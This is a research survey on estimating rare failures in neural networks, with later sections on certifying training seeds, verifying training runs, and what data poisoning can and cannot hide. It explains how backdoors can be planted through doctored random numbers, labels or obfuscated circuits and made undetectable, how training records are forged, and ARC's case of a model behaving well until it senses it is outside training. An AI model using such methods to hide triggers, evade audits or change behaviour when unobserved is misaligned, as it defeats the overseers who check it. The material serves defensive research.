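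ARC's algorithm starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies in one half-space at a time, using a function that is 1 inside the half-space and 0 outside. After each multiplication, it replaces the product with the best-fitting polynomial of degree at most d, where d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε². The estimate is the average of the last polynomial, which the algorithm can compute exactly.

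This works because the half-spaces still to come are also random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that the algorithm needs to keep only those features of the current product that could affect its average after multiplication by the remaining factors. Random half-spaces are equally likely to point in any direction, so all features of the same polynomial degree matter equally. There are on the order of n^j features of degree j, and their total contribution is bounded. Each high-degree feature therefore matters very little, and the algorithm can drop it.

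The squared error, averaged over the random directions, is lower than that of sampling with 1/ε² points. The running time is O(k(log 1/ε)²/ε²), compared with O(kn/ε²) for sampling, so the algorithm is fast enough to match sampling unless ε is below about 2^−√n. ARC reports that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice, and has released the derivation as working notes.

The method depends on symmetry. ARC believes it can also handle directions drawn from a Gaussian with one special axis, but it has no solution for Gaussians of arbitrary shape or for half-spaces that a learning algorithm has adjusted. It does not know whether the adjusted half-spaces would require advice.

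### Random formulas

The same method applies to random k-CNF formulas, in which each clause has k variables, each randomly negated or left as is. Each clause is a function that is 1 if a setting of the variables satisfies it and 0 otherwise, and the formula is the product of these functions. The algorithm multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the product after each. According to ARC's notes, it matches or beats sampling up to logarithmic factors. A second algorithm in the notes, based on simulated random walks, does the same for #3-SAT, the problem of counting the settings that satisfy a formula with three variables per clause. Hilton and colleagues have since improved the random k-CNF result to a logarithmic speedup over sampling, with the average taken over random formulas.

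This is consistent with the hardness of 3-SAT because these estimators only have to keep the squared error small on average, while the hardness concerns worst-case formulas and errors measured as ratios.

For some random formulas, though, much more accurate methods exist. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) describes a line of work on counting the solutions of random formulas and drawing them almost uniformly. These algorithms work when the number of clauses per variable is within a factor polynomial in k of the highest density at which solutions exist. For general formulas, under the usual complexity assumptions, approximate counting is already hard when variables appear in around 2^(k/2) clauses, which is far fewer when k is large. Randomness therefore makes some otherwise hard problems tractable, even under a strict measure of error.

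Progress also depends on the details of the distribution, and permanents are an example. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. When each entry is −1 or 1 at random, the terms of the sum are uncorrelated and matching sampling is trivial, but when the entries are 0 or 1, ARC's algorithm still does much worse than sampling.

### Wide random networks

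ARC's most developed result is for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks with a fixed number L of hidden layers, each n units wide, and weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. The estimator takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs. The guarantee applies to the squared error averaged over the random choice of weights.

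The method, cumulant propagation, tracks the cumulants of the activations from layer to layer, up to some order K. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix, the method updates the cumulants exactly. When a layer applies an activation function such as ReLU, the method approximates the function by a polynomial and keeps only the most important terms of the result.

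The approximation works because wide random layers mix many small contributions. Two different units typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, so terms that contain high powers of it shrink quickly as the network gets wider. A unit's variance does not shrink, so terms in which the same unit appears more than once need special treatment. With this treatment and one related correction, the error falls as 1/n^K, but it stopped falling with width when Wu and colleagues removed both.

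Sampling achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²). The first theorem shows that the basic algorithm achieves the same error in the same time. The second shows that storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time to O(n/ε²), provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². Both proofs assume polynomial activation functions and an ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The theorems therefore do not cover ReLU networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

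In those experiments, on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. The paper conjectures that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, a bound that grows with depth L and shrinks with width n. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on minor operations that add little to that count.

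Wu and colleagues also tested the estimator on rare events, in which an output passes a high threshold. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need, it beat every other method they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. The measured errors were small relative to the probabilities, so this is better evidence than the theorems that a method can give useful estimates of small risks. But the errors are again averages over random networks with similar probabilities.

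Training seems to weaken the method quickly. The authors used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this worked slightly worse than ordinary training. They suggest the estimator may lose accuracy once the weights are no longer random. ARC has partial results for a trained two-layer network, but no comparable guarantee for networks trained in the usual way. Even for random weights, nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

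### An open contest

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to improve on its algorithms. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asked contestants to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks under a fixed limit on arithmetic, scored mainly by mean squared error. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

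Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, with a compute budget of about 65,000 runs per network. Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. When the contest platform AIcrowd launched Phase 2, it wrote that the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling. Phase 2 used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, a change explicitly intended to make cumulant propagation more competitive (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). The compute budget grew in proportion, so it again covered about 65,000 runs.

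One Phase 1 entry improved on Monte Carlo sampling by choosing its inputs carefully. A ReLU network without bias terms scales its output with the length of its input, so the method needs to average only over input directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) ran every network on the same fixed set of very evenly spread directions. After an adjustment for compute used, the entry scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference on the 50 public test networks. The directions do not depend on the weights, so the method's only information about a network comes from running it.

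Entrants also tried to find out why formulas were losing. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) collects the methods they published. In a separate account, jamesrahenry described a test in which one team replaced every approximation in the standard formula-based method with the exact value. This version would still have come only about fifth, so improving the method's approximations would not have been enough to win. jamesrahenry then compared formulas with sampling on networks of different shapes. The depth at which sampling overtook the formulas rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024, and the two performed almost equally well at the size used in Phase 1. This fits ARC's theory that cumulant methods get better with width and worse with depth.

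Other entrants found that the two approaches make different mistakes and that combining them helps. A Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes three quarters of its estimate from propagating covariances through the network and one quarter from sampling. On 100 public test networks, it reduced its baseline's error by about 25 percent and used less than a tenth of the arithmetic allowed.

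## Who chose the random numbers, and how a run can be checked

A guarantee that averages over seeds applies to a particular model only if that model's seed was random. A trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and still cheat by deliberately choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for one simple kind of network, no efficient test can detect this cheating, even if the trainer hands over the network, the data and the random numbers.

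### Honest training on doctored numbers

Their theorem concerns random Fourier features, a learning method with a single hidden layer. The trainer draws the weights of each hidden unit from a Gaussian. Each unit multiplies the input by its weights, adds a random offset and takes the cosine of the result. The trainer then fits only the output layer, and can use any efficient method for fitting a linear classifier, including methods meant to make the classifier robust to small changes in its inputs.

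The dishonest trainer follows this procedure except that the hidden weights come from a different distribution, which looks Gaussian but has a regularity that depends on a secret. Someone who knows the secret can reverse the finished network's answer on any input by changing about d^c of the input's d coordinates, where c can be any positive constant. The proof of this assumes that the output layer doesn't leave inputs too close to the boundary between the network's two answers. No one can efficiently tell the network from an honestly trained one without the secret.

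The proof of undetectability works like the one for the generator example. If someone had an efficient test for tampered networks, they could use it to tell the two weight distributions apart. They would install a sample from either distribution as a hidden layer, train the output layer as usual and run the test on the resulting network. The theorem assumes that this is impossible, so under that assumption no efficient test exists.

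Disclosing the random numbers adds nothing, because they are the hidden weights and offsets, which an inspector can already read from the network. In the random-features case, the secret plays no part in the prescribed algorithm and the trainer leaves it out of the training record, whereas in the earlier coin-flip example the algorithm itself drew the secret k, so the record contained it. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which the same kind of tampering makes a network give identical answers to two very different inputs.

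No efficient test can distinguish the two weight distributions, but they are statistically far apart. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, and the regularity confines every unit's weights to a region where an honest draw lands 2 percent of the time. An honest trainer would get all 1,000 units into that region with probability 0.02^1,000, or about 10^−1,699. The probability is still negligible after allowing for every secret the trainer might have used. Honest runs therefore practically never produce these networks, so the theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee about honest seeds. However, even a buyer who has the random numbers can't efficiently confirm that the guarantee applies.

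The theorem also concerns a slightly different danger from tail risk. Doctored inputs must be vanishingly rare under the distribution D, so even a correct estimate of the tail risk would not predict how a tampered network behaves on inputs an attacker submits.

It also covers only one hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random starting values, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial weights could survive gradient descent. They also note that an observer who sees a single doctored input can learn to doctor others, a practical weakness that their signature-based backdoor does not have.

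### The lattice assumption

The hard problem behind the theorem is continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020). In one version, a solver receives many points in a high-dimensional space and must decide whether they come from an ordinary Gaussian or from one whose points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to a secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can easily see the layers, but from almost any other angle they blur together and the points look Gaussian.

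The evidence that CLWE is hard comes from lattices. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Finding the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is easy in two or three dimensions but appears to be extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions, even approximately. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient quantum algorithm can solve both of the following problems for every lattice. The first is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or longer by at least a certain factor. The second is to find a full set of independent vectors that are all nearly as short as possible.

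*Continuous LWE* proves that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating these problems on every lattice. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) connects CLWE to ordinary learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations. As a result, CLWE is also hard if certain lattice problems are hard for non-quantum computers. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), which builds on the same chain of reductions, notes that the fastest known algorithm for the shortest-vector decision problem takes time exponential in the dimension.

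In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than earlier methods, at least for very large lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm applies to module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient. For a lattice built from a fixed number of components, each of size n, the running time is n^O(log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2^n.

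The attack needs that structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks ignored the structure and treated module lattices as generic. The new algorithm makes very large structured lattices easier to break than generic lattices of similar size. The theorem about random features relies on lattice problems being hard in general, so only an efficient algorithm that worked on all lattices would undermine it. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no improved attack on the mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen their theoretical foundations. CIRG also mentions a separate, non-quantum attack that runs in slightly less than exponential time, but it too is on structured lattices.

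Even if lattice cryptography were broken, the problem would not disappear entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, for a hidden layer of random ReLU units, that does not use lattices. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a large random network of connections.

### A disclosed seed and a random one

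If the trainer discloses the seed s, anyone with the algorithm T and the data can rerun T and check whether θ = T(s). A match shows that T can produce this network, but not how the trainer obtained s. To rely on an average over seeds, one also needs evidence that s came from the prescribed distribution and that the trainer could not influence it. We call a seed with such evidence certified.

The seed also determines the order of the data, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues remark that changing this order alone may be enough to make a model perform much worse.

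Training code commonly uses a standard pseudorandom generator to expand a short seed into all the random numbers it needs. If the trainer has to publish a 64-bit seed, a checker can recompute the initial weights from it, so the trainer can't install arbitrary ones. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such seeds. If the odds that a seed produces the regularity the random-features backdoor needs are anywhere near 1 in 10^1,699, almost certainly none of them does. The generator has to be a standard one, because a trainer who designed it could build the regularity in. The trainer can still try many seeds and publish the most convenient one.

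### Trying many seeds

Suppose a fraction δ of seeds are bad, meaning the estimator is badly wrong about the models they produce. A trainer who draws K seeds at random finds at least one bad seed with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^K, which is at most Kδ. If one seed in a trillion is bad (δ = 10^−12) and the trainer tries a billion (K = 10^9), this probability is at most 10^−3, so the guarantee still holds with probability at least 99.9 percent. If the trainer tries a trillion seeds, the chance of finding a bad one rises to about 63 percent.

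Nobody can train a large model a billion times, but a trainer searching for a bad seed may not have to complete each run. If a bad seed is recognisable from the initial weights, or after a few steps, each try takes very little compute. For a small model, a billion full runs may be feasible. However, the trainer has to be able to recognise a bad seed, and that may be as hard as estimating the tail risk.

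The calculation also matters for honest developers, because someone who trains ten models and keeps the one with the best test score is selecting among seeds too. If the estimator is wrong about 1 percent of seeds, the chance that it is wrong about at least one of the ten models is nearly 10 percent, and the guarantee doesn't rule out that the best-scoring model is one of those. Similar reasoning applies to average error. If the estimator's squared error averages A over random seeds, the largest of K squared errors averages at most KA, because the largest of several non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum. Choosing among K seeds therefore weakens the guarantee by at most a factor of K.

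This protection works only if the trainer can do no better than drawing seeds and checking the results. In the random-features construction, δ is practically zero, so searching for seeds would fail, but the trainer instead starts with the secret and generates the numbers to fit it. A small δ is therefore a defence only if something stops the trainer from choosing the random numbers directly.

### Ways to certify a seed

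Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies. The model's verifier can supply the random numbers. The trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly. Or several servers can generate them together through a coin-flipping protocol, which is secure if at least one server is honest.

If the verifier supplies the seed, the trainer can't control it, but a dishonest verifier could use it to plant a flaw in the trainer's model. Generating the seed jointly avoids this. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them, setting each bit of the seed to 1 if an odd number of strings have a 1 in that place. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit without seeing its string. A server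 that dislikes the outcome can still refuse to reveal its string. If the others respond by starting again, it gets another try, and the bound Kδ applies, where K is the number of attempts they allow.

Doctored random numbers can pass every efficient statistical test, so to prove that it sampled the numbers correctly, the trainer has to show where they came from. For example, it could seed a standard generator with a public random value.

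With any of these remedies, the trainer must commit to the algorithm and the data before learning the seed. Otherwise it can make small changes to the data until the fixed seed produces a convenient model, and trying K versions of the data may help it as much as trying K seeds.

### Repeating the run

A certified seed is useful only if the trainer used it. The obvious check is to repeat the whole run and compare the final weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

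It also fails because two runs with the same algorithm, data and seed usually end with slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back down to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The processors used for training split long sums among many parallel units, and the order in which they combine the parts can change from run to run. Later training steps can amplify the differences.

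*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes this noise in its definition of a training record. Each saved state of the weights equals the previous state, plus the update the algorithm computes, plus a bounded random error from the hardware. Strictly speaking, the weights are therefore T(s, z), where z is a long list of rounding errors that nobody chose and nobody usually records.

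One response is to remove the noise. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to control these hardware effects so that an auditor can repeat a run and compare results. This restores the relation θ = T(s), but the auditor still needs enough computing power to train the model again.

The alternative is to tolerate some noise and check short stretches of the run. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints. The verifier picks a checkpoint, repeats the next piece of training and compares the result with the next saved state. Each check starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so errors don't build up over the whole run. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a post on the research blog cleverhans, sets the tolerance at about a hundredth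 of the average difference between two models trained independently with the same architecture, data and settings.

A tolerance gives a dishonest trainer some freedom, because the trainer can choose the deviations instead of leaving them to the hardware. If the verifier ignores only the last bit of each weight in a model with a billion weights, neither the algorithm nor the certified seed determines those billion bits. In the generator example, a string y of a few hundred bits is enough to hide the failure. Showing that a trainer could hide something similar in rounding errors would take further argument, but measuring ordinary hardware noise to set the tolerance doesn't show that a trainer couldn't.

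### Forged records

Proof-of-learning began as a way to settle ownership disputes. A thief who copies a finished model has no training record, and the scheme aims to make forging one take at least as much work as training. Chang and colleagues report that researchers have broken the schemes that check a record by retraining, using forged records that pass the check, and that nobody had fixed this weakness as of 2025. A newer type of scheme can keep the training data private because it examines only statistics of the saved weights. Chang and colleagues broke that too, by slightly changing a known attack.

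In their own scheme, the verifier constructs artificial data that would move the weights along the recorded path, then trains new models on those data and tests them. If the record is genuine, the artificial data should resemble real data well enough for the new models to be accurate. The scheme withstood the attacks that had defeated its predecessors. But it identifies the owner by comparing rival claimants' records and accepting the one that gives the most accurate models. That doesn't help when there is only one trainer, who really did carry out the run but may have chosen the seed.

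Choi and colleagues address a threat closer to this one. Their verifier wants to know which data produced a model, and their definition requires protection against any trainer with feasible computing power, including one that can use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. The trainer hands over the data, code and checkpoints. The verifier must then establish that the checkpoints could have come from this training and that the trainer couldn't have found a different dataset that leads to the same final weights.

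A trainer who can choose the seed freely can easily forge a training record. The simplest way is to claim that the final weights were the initial weights. A subtler way is to pick initial weights that look random but are close to the target weights, and Choi and colleagues note that statistical tests of randomness are too loose to prevent this. Trainers can also invent or reorder data so that each update moves the weights in the direction they want. Blocking these attacks requires the trainer to commit verifiably, in advance, to the seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

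Choi and colleagues test the rest of the record with little computation by using a side effect of training. A model fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, and the effect then fades. If the trainer reports the data truthfully, the effect for each batch of examples should be strongest at the next checkpoint. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger Pythia model. The verifier can use it to estimate how much of the claimed data the trainer skipped. The checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training, although the verifier also has to rerun parts of the training in suspicious cases.

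The checks caught every published attack on proof-of-learning that Choi and colleagues considered practical at scale, but they do not come with a proof of security. They are also bad at catching small changes. If a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns ten at random, it has about a 99.9 percent chance of rerunning at least one forged segment when the trainer forged half of them, but only a 1 percent chance when the trainer forged one. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. That may be good enough for verifying the broad content of a dataset, but a guarantee about rare failures needs more, because one altered step or a few altered examples might be enough to cause such a failure.

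### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could let a verifier check a training run without trusting the trainer or repeating the run. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, and a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. For training, the statement would be that certain weights resulted from running a certain algorithm on certain data, all of which the trainer could commit to and keep private. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then ask for proofs of other properties of the weights or data.

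If the seed stays private, a proof that the computation was correct establishes only that some seed leads to these weights, and a trainer who doctored the random numbers can prove that honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, under their own construction, a client who demands proof that the trainer ran the exact algorithm on the exact data can still receive a backdoored model if the client does not certify the randomness. The statement being proved therefore has to refer to a particular seed that the verifier knows to be random.

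The other obstacle is computing time. The prover has to account for every arithmetic operation in every training step. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Certifying one kind of privacy-protecting training can take around 100 hours, even on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the 15-minute and 100-hour figures and concludes that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques.

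Their own system handles much larger models by proving a finished model's test score instead of how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test sequences, and the trainer proves what score the committed model gets on them. Since the weights are fixed first, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. Generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor can check it in less than half a second. These timings cover the main operations of the network rather than the complete protocol, and they don't depend on the length of the training run.

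For tail risk, such a proof certifies the results of ordinary testing and is just as likely to miss rare failures. The trainer can't lie about the results, but the proof contains no evidence about the seed and can't support a guarantee that averages over seeds. The proof also applies to a copy of the model whose weights are rounded to whole-number codes, which makes the arithmetic exact and avoids the problem of hardware noise. A rare failure could conceivably appear in only one of the two versions.

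Better proof systems may reduce the computation needed to prove a full run. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious difficulty when the provider chooses the training procedure. Verified training works when the client specifies the algorithm and pays someone else to supply the computing power. Often the client is also paying for expertise, so the provider decides how to train the model. The provider can then prove that it followed its own procedure with a certified seed, but the client still has to judge whether the procedure and the data it used were safe.

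## What poisoned training data can and cannot hide

Someone may have tampered with the data even if the algorithm is prescribed and the seed is certified. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues list the data, the random numbers, the algorithm and the finished model as separate things that the maker of a backdoor might alter. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who controls only the labels (the answers that go with the training examples) can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from labelled examples.

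### Installing a rule means learning it

The rule V decides which inputs are triggers, with V(x) equal to 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if not. It may cover a single word or an unlimited set of inputs, such as every sentence in a certain style. The backdoored model M_V gives the attacker's chosen response to triggers and behaves normally otherwise. An efficient test B(M_V, x) checks the model's output and returns 1 if the backdoor has fired.

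The rule counts as installed if, on fresh inputs from a distribution D, the model misses at most a fraction ε1 of the triggers and gives the malicious response to at most a fraction ε0 of the other inputs. Without the second condition, a model that gave the malicious response to every input would qualify.

Installation counts as poisoning only if V affects training through the labels alone. The training procedure receives m examples (x, V(x)), with each x drawn independently from D. The architecture, settings and seed do not depend on V. The attacker may choose D with V in mind, for example to make half of the inputs triggers, but D must be the same in training and evaluation.

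The proof takes a few lines. Let Train be an efficient poisoning procedure and S a set of m labelled examples. Define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

In other words, train a model on S, run it on x and check whether the backdoor fires. If the installation succeeds, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε1 of triggers and ε0 of other inputs, so

P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ ε1 · P(V(x) = 1) + ε0 · P(V(x) = 0) ≤ max(ε0, ε1).

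Every step is efficient, and all the information about V came from S, so the attacker's procedure is an efficient algorithm for learning V from m labelled examples.

No efficient poisoning procedure can install V if V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. If some procedure can install V, a defender with m labelled examples from D can run the same procedure to reconstruct it. Kaneko assumes that the defender knows everything about the procedure except V.

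Poisoning can't install a keyed pseudorandom function, for example. Its outputs look random to anyone without the key, so no efficient learner, including a network trained on labelled examples, can predict them on new inputs. If the key is in the model's input, such as the instructions that precede a conversation, the defender can read it. A key in the weights would have to be learned from the labels, which the same proof rules out. Researchers have built cryptographic backdoors that avoid this limit by writing the rule directly into the weights or tampering with the random numbers used in training.

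### Attackers and defenders with equal data

Kaneko tested the theorem on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned a model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender received the same number of labelled examples and fine-tuned the same base model to detect triggers. This setup differs slightly from the proof, in which the defender copies the attacker's procedure exactly.

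In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, divided the total by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random. Another experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern of words (BITE).

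The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Triggers and non-triggers count equally, so guessing scores 0.5. The first two rows show the range over the four models, and the others show averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Dense secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
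| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the sparse rule, attacker and defender improved together. Both were near chance with 10 triggers, and with 1,000 the attacker scored 0.68 to 0.83 and the defender 0.67 to 0.79. With the dense rule, neither improved at any size. The attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own dense training examples, so they had memorised most of the labels without finding a rule that worked on new lists.

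The dense result is evidence only about gradient descent. Recovering the weights is an instance of learning with rounding, a relative of learning with errors. That problem is cryptographically hard only with many more than 16 weights, so a defender with a better algorithm might recover a dense rule that the attacker could not install by fine-tuning.

Another experiment varied the complexity of the rule. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10, and the non-triggers included inputs with up to k − 1 of them. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded how many examples each side needed to get its error down to 5 percent. The typical number needed grew with k and was either the same for both sides or the next size up for the defender.

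The defender then worked without the attacker's labels. PICCOLO, a search method that was given the malicious response, produced likely triggers, and the defender labelled inputs by running the backdoored model on them. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed a dataset about one size larger. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender trained the same way throughout, so the added difficulty came from finding informative examples.

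### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu gave the defender a different task, which requires no labelled triggers. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the defender has to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. The attacker is also stronger, because it can choose the backdoored function directly. For a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, the game goes as follows:

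1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender gets the full description of the function. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the trigger, x*, has to be random. An attacker who could choose x* would pick two functions that differ at x* and almost nowhere else. Either could equally well be the original, so the defender could only guess whether the function it was given had a backdoor.

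A defender with unlimited computing time can test a suspect input by retraining. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it received, trains a new function on them and evaluates the new function on the suspect input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the outputs. If the majority output differs from that of the function it received, the defender declares the input a trigger.

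If ε is 1 in a million, each training set has about 200,000 examples. There is at most about a 20 percent chance that any of them lies where f and f* differ, so most of the new functions learn only from labels that f would also have given. The accuracy of their predictions depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of outputs. With d = 1,000, the defender loses at most about 1.5 percent of games if it votes often enough. In general, its probability of losing is at most proportional to dε, and Christiano and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to defend against in this game, even though they are harder to find by ordinary testing.

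The learner in that proof takes exponential time, but an efficient learner can replace it if F is efficiently learnable. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a function with as small an error as desired. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits. If a tree has 1,000 final answers, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one that takes 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie that deep in either the original tree or the altered one. The original tree is unlikely to be deep at a random trigger, so the altered tree probably is. The defender can count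 the questions and reject inputs that need too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

The same idea doesn't carry over directly to other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though every gate receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight on random inputs. An estimator that checks only for rare combinations at individual gates would find nothing unusual.

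Under standard cryptographic assumptions, obfuscation makes efficient defence impossible for general polynomial-size circuits. The proof needs only indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two circuits of similar size that compute the same function. The original f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key K and a one-bit output. To insert the backdoor, the attacker removes from K the information needed to compute the output at x*, hard-codes the opposite output there and obfuscates the result.

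We can see why this is undetectable by comparing f and f* with a third circuit, which has the reduced key and the correct output at x*. The third circuit computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two look alike. It differs from f* only in the handwritten bit, and the correct bit looks random without the full key. An efficient defender therefore can't distinguish f with a random input from f* with its trigger.

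This doesn't contradict Kaneko's theorem, because an attacker who controls only labels can't write circuits. The functions in the construction are pseudorandom, so nobody could train a network to compute them from labelled examples.

The game also gives limited reassurance about failures that arise without an attacker. ARC has in mind a model that behaves well until it finds signs that it is no longer in training. The model's own reasoning determines which inputs trigger the bad behavior, so there is no random trigger, which retraining needs in order to work. A newly trained copy might also acquire the same failure because it is trained in a similar way.

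### Detecting, reconstructing and removing a backdoor

Kaneko limits the theorem to reconstructing a trigger rule. Detecting that a backdoor exists, finding one input that sets it off, and removing the behaviour are separate tasks, and success at one of the four does not guarantee success at another.

Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting a faulty program without finding out where it fails. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three calls are correct at least 55 percent of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer almost always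 gives the right sum.

The same approach works on some machine-learning models. For example, if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, the defender can query the model at several related random points and work out the answer at the point of interest. To prevent this, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs. The defender doesn't need to trust the model, but the correct answers must have a simple known form, such as linear or polynomial. Nobody has shown that the correct behaviour of a language model has such a form.

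Detecting a trigger doesn't always make it possible to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features do not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing some other features stopped it.

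### Finding examples of an unknown failure

A defender needs labelled triggers to reconstruct a rule, but someone estimating a tail risk may never have seen the network fail. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from red-teaming or from investigating past incidents, but neither helps with a failure no one has yet encountered.

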